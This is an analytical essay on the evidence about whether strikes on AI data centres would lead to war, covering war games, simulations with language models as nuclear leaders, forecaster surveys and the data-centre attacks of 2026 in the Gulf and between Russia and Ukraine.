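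The outcome of a war game can depend as much on its script as on its players. Air University's *Exercising Armageddon*, a US Air Force publication, reports that the controllers of many exercises steer them away from a nuclear exchange, or end them once one begins. Records of such exercises would therefore show few nuclear wars. Other designers write nuclear use into the game. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes an exercise at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, designed to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into a war between the United States and China. Because the escalation was planned, the game can show only what players do afterwards, and is no evidence that such a war would go nuclear.

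Schneider and colleagues gave their teams a list of 16 possible actions. A fixed list makes teams easy to compare, but it may also show them options they would not have thought of, or leave out the compromise they would have preferred. For this reason, Lin-Greenberg let his teams write their own plans.

Publication adds another selection effect. Governments keep many games secret, and a game that ends in nuclear war attracts more attention than one that ends in diplomacy. Less dramatic results are sometimes published. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports randomised crisis games from 2023 in which players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power. The games varied how much players knew about the rival's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy. However, the games treated AI as a tool of the rival's security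 services and did not cover a race to build AI that might dominate everyone else.

### Games about a race to advanced AI

In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and technology companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the lessons three facilitators drew from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The players usually split into American and Chinese blocs, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators say running the games made them considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

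This is the closest thing to evidence on the choice that MAIM describes, and it suggests that people who accept the premise of a decisive AI lead will run risks that nuclear states have so far avoided. But the evidence is weak, because it consists of the facilitators' recollections, with no count of how many games ended in attacks or what the attacks hit. One aim of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so its designers had reason to make a race feel dangerous. Players near the end of a game also have little to lose by starting a war, because the game will finish before they face the consequences.

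RAND, an American research organisation, has run 52 games on artificial general intelligence (AGI), using nine scenarios, by Rich Girven's count. Each game lasted about two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then says it has reached AGI. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive responses and were more willing to consider options that might endanger stability between the two countries.

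The players in those six runs all saw the same intelligence about China, so their disagreement came from what they believed about the technology. That makes it hard to predict a real leader's decision from the average player's. An American president or Chinese leader who believed unusually strongly in a first-mover advantage could be far more willing to strike than most of the players.

In at least one other recent game about AI development, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and wiped out much of the world's computing power. A single game with no comparison can't show whether the missiles changed what the other players did next. Lin-Greenberg made this kind of comparison for aircraft, but no one seems to have published an experiment in which some teams lose a data centre and others lose, say, an airbase of similar value. Such a study would not be difficult to run, and it would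 bear more directly on premise 3, the claim that AI strikes resemble past clashes, than any existing game does. The scenario exercise that CNAS has proposed would be a start, but a single exercise about whether to intervene would not provide this comparison.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can also replace the players with large language models, which are cheap and always available. The best-known experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

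Each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the situation and a forecast of its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The actions came from a list of 30, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of these actions, without numbers or ranks.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games played by AI models, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026). Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

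These results differ sharply from the historical record, and several features of the design may have contributed. Every game had a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, whereas real nuclear crises have usually ended in some kind of bargain. Payne also included random accidents that replaced a model's chosen action, always with a more escalatory one. Because each game opened in a crisis, none could show general deterrence preventing one.

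Deadlines also strongly affected the models' results. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes one model as passive in open-ended games, but says it would launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant defeat. A race to superintelligence could impose a similar deadline on a government that was behind. But only three models played the 21 games, so the effective number of cases is small, and the results apply to those models, not to newer ones.

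Results from other games differ on whether language models are more aggressive than people. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a game about Taiwan, the team led by AI was more cautious than the human team. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team and backed down when it faced the human team. One comparison is too little to show that toughness works, but it illustrates that a player's restraint does not guarantee a peaceful outcome.

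League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and they conclude that nobody knows yet why the models escalate. If the models have learned something true about how leaders behave, the result is evidence about leaders, but if they escalate because the prompt looks like a game to be won, the result only shows the effect of the prompt.

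Leo Keay makes a related criticism in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. He thinks abstract scenarios like Payne's offer little insight into real escalation. His own simulations use concrete cases, such as a war over Taiwan in 2030, and he runs them hundreds of times. He gives the AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and makes it weigh escalation against restraint before it decides. In his results, nuclear use tends to come when a side is about to lose the conventional war, well before its survival is in doubt. It usually stays limited, and the fighting most often ends in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

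Keay's results fit the historical record better than Payne's, partly because Keay gave his model that record to read. A model that has just read about crises in which leaders held back is likely to simulate leaders who do the same. Keay also reports that human exercises reached similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible, but that agreement is weaker evidence because the model had also read lessons from war games. Payne says simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. For nuclear decisions, those patterns come mostly from the same few crises, so better calibration makes a simulation more realistic but less independent of those crises.

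Neither set of simulations tested a strike on an AI facility. Given Keay's finding about conventional defeat, a simulation of such a strike could test whether a government that had lost its leading AI project would see that as a setback or as the loss of a war.

### What forecasters add

Forecasters can consider every kind of evidence at once, including strikes that never happened, and surveying them does not require a scripted crisis. Williams, Karger and colleagues, in a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, asked about the risk by 2045 of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. The median estimate was 5% among specialists and 1% among people with strong forecasting records.

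Both figures are low and seem consistent with the long record of restraint, but they are not separate evidence of low risk, because the forecasters know that record and many will have started from it. Suppose ten clashes without nuclear use have lowered a planner's estimate of the risk per clash from 10% to 5%. The planner then consults a forecaster who began with the same prior, read about the same ten clashes and also says 5%. This forecast adds no new information, so the planner's estimate should stay at 5%. Treating it as another ten clashes without nuclear use would count the same history twice and lower the estimate to 3.3%.

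Surveying more specialists helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of the survey's 110 specialists have a correlation of 0.5, because they have read the same books and argue from the same crises, the correction for related cases makes them equivalent to about two independent forecasters. A million specialists with that correlation would also be equivalent to about two. The gap between 5% and 1% may reflect the two groups' starting assumptions more than anything one group knows and the other doesn't.

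Forecasters with strong records earned them mostly on events that happen often enough to score, such as elections, and nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. These forecasters may still be better than most people at avoiding common errors, and a specialist may know something about Chinese or Russian command arrangements that isn't evident from the list of clashes. Such knowledge would be independent evidence, but a percentage alone doesn't show how much the forecast relied on it.

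The forecasters also answered a different question from the one a planner would ask. A forecast for the years to 2045 includes the chance that leaders will avoid the most dangerous actions, so strategic selection is built into it. If a forecaster thought a missile strike on a rival's AI data centre had a 2% chance of happening by 2045, and a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe if it did, the strike would add only one percentage point to the total forecast risk. The relevant figure for a leader about to order the strike would be 50%.

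## The attacks on data centres in 2026

War-game designers have barely studied the loss of a data centre, but it happened repeatedly in two wars during 2026. Iran attacked American-owned sites in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), from a charity that studies pollution caused by war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October and notes that more followed. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles. None of the known attacks was a peacetime strike by one nuclear-armed state on another's leading AI facility.

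### Iran's attacks in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran on 28 February. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A drone also came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Fortune (2026), AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Banking apps across the region stopped working. In September AWS concluded that it could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, although most customers had used backups to resume work elsewhere.

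Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the data centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* questions this, because American rules normally keep government and military data in the United States or on American military bases. Iran may instead have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties to Washington, or to alarm investors. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) finds the military explanation more convincing, since American forces used the AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But that doesn't show that the data centres Iran attacked were used for this.

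On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the site held salary records for the Revolutionary Guards and the army, and that the strike disrupted their pay. The same day, a news outlet linked to the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates, all facilities of American companies. An Iranian drone reportedly hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, also reports damage to an Oracle site there. A ceasefire was in place by mid-May.

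### Strikes between Russia and Ukraine

Russia began attacking Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. On 25 September it hit a Kyiv office building that housed one of the telecoms company Datagroup's data centres. At least three people died, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Datagroup kept its own services running from backup sites, but *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that 100,000 households lost their connections. The next day Russia hit a second Kyiv data centre, owned by Cosmonova. The data centre had to shut down, which took several television channels off the air.

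Russia's defence ministry said that the sites "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’*, 2026). The post suggests that the attacks were meant at least partly to disrupt civilian life.

Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on three sites owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company, in Sasovo, Vladimir and the Kaluga region. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said they had disabled several modules at the Kaluga site, which it called Yandex's largest, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). On 14 October Ukraine hit a large data centre at Balakovo owned by Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank and Yandex's main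 rival in AI. A nuclear power plant stands close to the site, but nobody reported damage to it. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also lists a server farm of the social network VKontakte among the sites hit.

The press presented these strikes as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions. According to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, Ukraine said it was answering Russian attacks on Ukrainian data sites. Ukraine could have had both motives, but a reprisal is easier for the other side to understand, and perhaps to tolerate, than an attempt to stop its technical progress for good.

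The sites Ukraine hit held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported in November that most services were working again, though full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

Russia's reported reactions were largely defensive. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet, reported in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that Russia's digital ministry had talked to the military about protecting data centres and that Russian companies were looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus. President Putin held an unannounced meeting on information security on the day of the Balakovo attack, but the Kremlin denied any connection. Russia also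 continued its own strikes. On 7 December its defence ministry announced an attack on a data centre of the telecoms company Ukrtelecom in Kharkiv, Sputnik reported in *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026).

### Comparing the attacks with a peacetime strike

Five features help show how closely each attack resembles a strike on a rival's AI project: who has nuclear weapons, whether a war is already under way, whose territory the site is on, who owns the site, and whether it trains frontier AI (the most advanced models). In the table, the "host" is the state where the site stood.

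| Attack | Nuclear weapons: attacker / host | War already under way? | Territory | Owner | Trained frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on AWS sites, March and April | No / no | Yes | Emirates, Bahrain | American company | Not known to |
| Apparently the US or Israel on Bank Sepah, March | Yes / no | Yes | Iran | Iranian state bank | No |
| Iran on Oracle, April | No / no | Yes | Emirates | American company | Not known to |
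| Russia on Datagroup, Cosmonova and Ukrtelecom, September to December | Yes / no | Yes | Ukraine | Companies operating in Ukraine | Not known to |
| Ukraine on Yandex, October | No / yes | Yes | Russia | Russian company | No, but it housed supercomputers for Russian models |
| Ukraine on Sberbank, October | No / yes | Yes | Russia | State-controlled Russian bank | No, its supercomputer was due in 2027 |
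| Ukraine on VKontakte, October | No / yes | Yes | Russia | Russian company | Not known to |

The Yandex attacks are the closest match. They destroyed equipment inside a nuclear-armed state, at sites belonging to one of its leading AI developers. All three of Yandex's working supercomputers were at the sites Ukraine hit, though neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether any supercomputers were damaged. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, it had been fighting Russia for more than four years, and Yandex was not close to leading the world in AI. Yandex's supercomputers used a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, and the most powerful one ranked 101st in the world.

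Sberbank estimates that Russia trails the United States and China in AI by up to nine months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of three to five years, and predicts that the drone strikes will have little effect on the global race. On either estimate, Russian leaders had no reason to think that the strikes had deprived them of a lead in AI. A government that lost the world's most advanced AI project would have much more to avenge, and more reason to fear what its rival would do next.

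Ownership also makes the Gulf attacks hard to compare with a strike on American soil. The explosions happened in the Emirates and Bahrain, but an American company lost the equipment, so each government could see the attack as partly another country's problem. The government attacked could not see it that way if a missile hit an American company's data centre in Virginia or a Chinese company's in Inner Mongolia.

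Even if all 27 attacks in the October count were fully documented, they would provide little more information than two cases, because the same few governments made decisions about them in the same two wars. There are still no cases of the exact event that worries planners.

### Why a war can hide escalation

In both the Gulf and Ukraine, a large war had already begun before anyone attacked a data centre in 2026. The attacks could therefore show only whether the fighting would grow or turn nuclear, not whether hitting a data centre would start a war between states at peace.

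Suppose a government responds to the loss of a data centre by launching 50 extra drones. If it already launches between 200 and 400 a night, nobody outside its military could identify the response, and an analyst would record no escalation. If it had been at peace, the same 50 drones would start a war, and the analyst would record a disaster.

This problem is extreme in the Gulf attacks. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and by Georgia Tech's count only four struck data centres. Others hit airports and hotels. Anything the Emirates or the United States did afterwards was a response to the whole bombardment.

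The absence of a visible jump during a war is only weak evidence that a peacetime strike on a data centre would stay limited. Suppose a planner starts out thinking it equally likely that such a strike would usually start a large war (the dangerous theory) or usually stay limited (the safe theory). In a war that is already violent, there would probably be no visible jump under either theory, so let the chance of seeing none be 90% under the dangerous theory and 95% under the safe one. After seeing no jump, the planner should raise the probability of the safe theory from 50% to about 51%. If the planner instead saw a real peacetime strike stay limited, which might have a 20% chance under the dangerous theory and a 90% chance under the safe one, the probability should rise from 50% to about 82%. These figures are invented, but the results differ because the two theories make nearly the same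 prediction about a war and very different ones about peacetime.

The Ukrainian strikes provide some evidence against the view that a nuclear-armed state would treat any attack on its AI infrastructure as a reason for nuclear war. Russia lost the use of important computing sites on its own territory and did not respond with nuclear weapons, just as it had not after Ukraine damaged its long-range bombers in 2025. This is weaker evidence about an attack by another nuclear power, because Russian leaders did not have to wonder whether Ukraine's drones were the start of a nuclear first strike. Russia had also attacked Ukrainian data centres first, whereas an American or Chinese strike in peacetime would not follow such an exchange.

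The attacks also continued after the first strike. Iran hit data centres in the Gulf, a missile hit one in Tehran ten days later, and Iran then threatened 29 more sites and attacked again. Russia hit Ukrainian data centres, Ukraine hit Russian ones, and Russia continued its strikes. Apart from Ukraine's stated reason for its October strikes, there is little proof that one attack caused the next, and governments at war may have planned all of them anyway. Still, these cases, like the older clashes, give no reason to expect the victim of an attack to spare the attacker's own data centres.

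### Sites that nobody attacked

The attackers of 2026 chose targets they could reach and were prepared to hit. Georgia Tech suggests that the AWS sites may have been targets of opportunity, because they were large, fairly fragile and had no dedicated air defences. Most American and Chinese data centres are inside their own countries, which the Modern War Institute thinks protects them from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". These sites matter most in the MAIM debate, but the record of attacks includes none of them.

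Iran also made threats that it is not known to have carried out. The most relevant was against Stargate UAE, a five-gigawatt campus under construction near Abu Dhabi that is meant to become one of the largest AI sites in the world. Iran may have held back because it feared the American response, which would be strategic selection. But it may also have lacked weapons that could get through, preferred to hit data centres already in operation, or run out of time before the ceasefire. Public sources do not show which of these reasons mattered, so the case can't be counted as a strike that fear of escalation prevented.

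The threat may have had an effect without an attack. By October the Stargate plan was reportedly under review, and war insurance in the Gulf had become more expensive. If a threat makes a rival move or shrink a project, whoever made it has no need to strike, and no attack is recorded. A list of attacks therefore omits some of the most successful coercion, as well as some of the most dangerous strikes.

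Iran renewed its threats in October, while the fighting was paused. *Inside America's $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, warned that further American aggression could put data centres and AI facilities across the region at risk. In Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), a security official went further, saying there would be "no more red lines" if Iran were attacked. All these warnings concerned what Iran would do if war resumed. They are evidence that Iran now includes data centres in its war plans, or wants others to think so, but they don't indicate whether it would launch a surprise attack in peacetime.

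Selection also affects what is known about the damage. Yandex and Sberbank have an interest in keeping quiet about broken supercomputers, while Fire Point, which sells drones, has an interest in making the damage sound severe. Outages that millions of customers notice reach the news within minutes, but the loss of a half-trained AI model might never become public, even though it would be the most important evidence on whether a strike can delay an AI project.

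### Data centres as ordinary targets

The attacks may nevertheless change what leaders do in future. OBrien (2026) argues in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* that data centres will now count as effective and legitimate targets, and that states will almost certainly attack them even in conflicts short of war. If he is right, governments learned from the two wartime episodes of 2026 that they could hit such sites, give a brief explanation and carry on.

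There is a good deal to support this view. Before 2026, Delaney could describe physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects as far outside current norms. A government planning such a strike today has dozens of precedents, and it can use a justification that Iran and Russia have both given, that the site helps the enemy's armed forces. It could easily say the same of American or Chinese AI companies, because armed forces increasingly use commercial models. A victim that has seen many such attacks on the news might also be less shocked, and so less likely to retaliate with something much worse.

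But a target that is routinely attacked in wartime can still be extremely dangerous to attack in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine have spent years bombing each other's refineries, power stations and ports, but this does not mean that the United States could destroy a Chinese refinery in peacetime and expect a mild response. The attacks on data centres may show only that states already at war will attack them, as they do refineries.

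O'Brien's argument is stronger for a war between the United States and China that has already begun, for example over Taiwan. The Modern War Institute points out that companies are building data centres in southern Taiwan and in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore where both American and Chinese firms have invested. An attack on an American-owned site in Johor during such a war would resemble Iran's attacks on AWS, since the site would be in a third country and fighting would already be under way. The record of 2026 is a reasonable guide to whether planners would consider such an attack, but a weaker guide to the response, because no attack so far has had nuclear-armed states on both sides.

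Familiarity with such attacks could also lead governments to promise a harsher response. Emily Harding of CSIS wants the United States to declare that an attack on critical American companies' assets is an attack on the country itself, and to meet the first test of that policy with "decisive force". If the United States adopted this policy, a drone strike like those of 1 March, even outside American territory, could set off a much larger American response than the damage alone would. The attacks that made data centres look like normal targets would then also have lowered the threshold for escalation.

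The attacks are better evidence about whether a strike would work than about how the victim would respond, because a strike does much the same physical damage in war and in peace. The results give little reason to hope that one strike would be enough. Datagroup's services never stopped, most of AWS's customers recovered, and Yandex had restored most of its services about a month after losing parts of three sites. Chips are harder to replace than services are to restore, at least for Russia, which has to buy them indirectly because of sanctions. An American developer could order more from Nvidia, which supports Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that a single strike would be enough.

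### Evidence that could decide between the two views

The closest to a peacetime case came on 18 October, when someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania. The Lithuanian prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the real target was probably equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. Lithuania has no nuclear weapons of its own, though it belongs to NATO, and a failed arson attempt is much less severe than a missile strike. The incident gives some support to OBrien's prediction about conflicts short of war, but it should be classed as covert sabotage, which the victim can treat as a crime.

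A more useful test would be an open attack on a data centre by Iran or Israel during a ceasefire. If the ceasefire held, that would suggest that governments see such sites as minor targets. If the attack restarted the war, that would suggest that the attacks of 2026 didn't cause escalation because the war was already under way. One such case would be better evidence than another dozen strikes on Kyiv or Kaluga, although it would still not involve two nuclear powers.

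Researchers could also look for evidence in the current wars by checking whether Russia launched more missiles and drones in the weeks after the Yandex strikes than in the weeks before, and making the same comparison for strikes on refineries. A clear rise after only the data-centre attacks would show that Russian leaders consider these sites special, even when their country is far behind in AI. Finding no rise would be less informative, because Russia may already have been launching everything it could.

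Governments' statements are weaker evidence than their actions but are available sooner. O'Brien's view would gain support if American and Chinese officials began to discuss data centres alongside power stations and ports, with no special warning. It would lose support if either government publicly said it would treat the destruction of its main AI sites like an attack on its nuclear forces.
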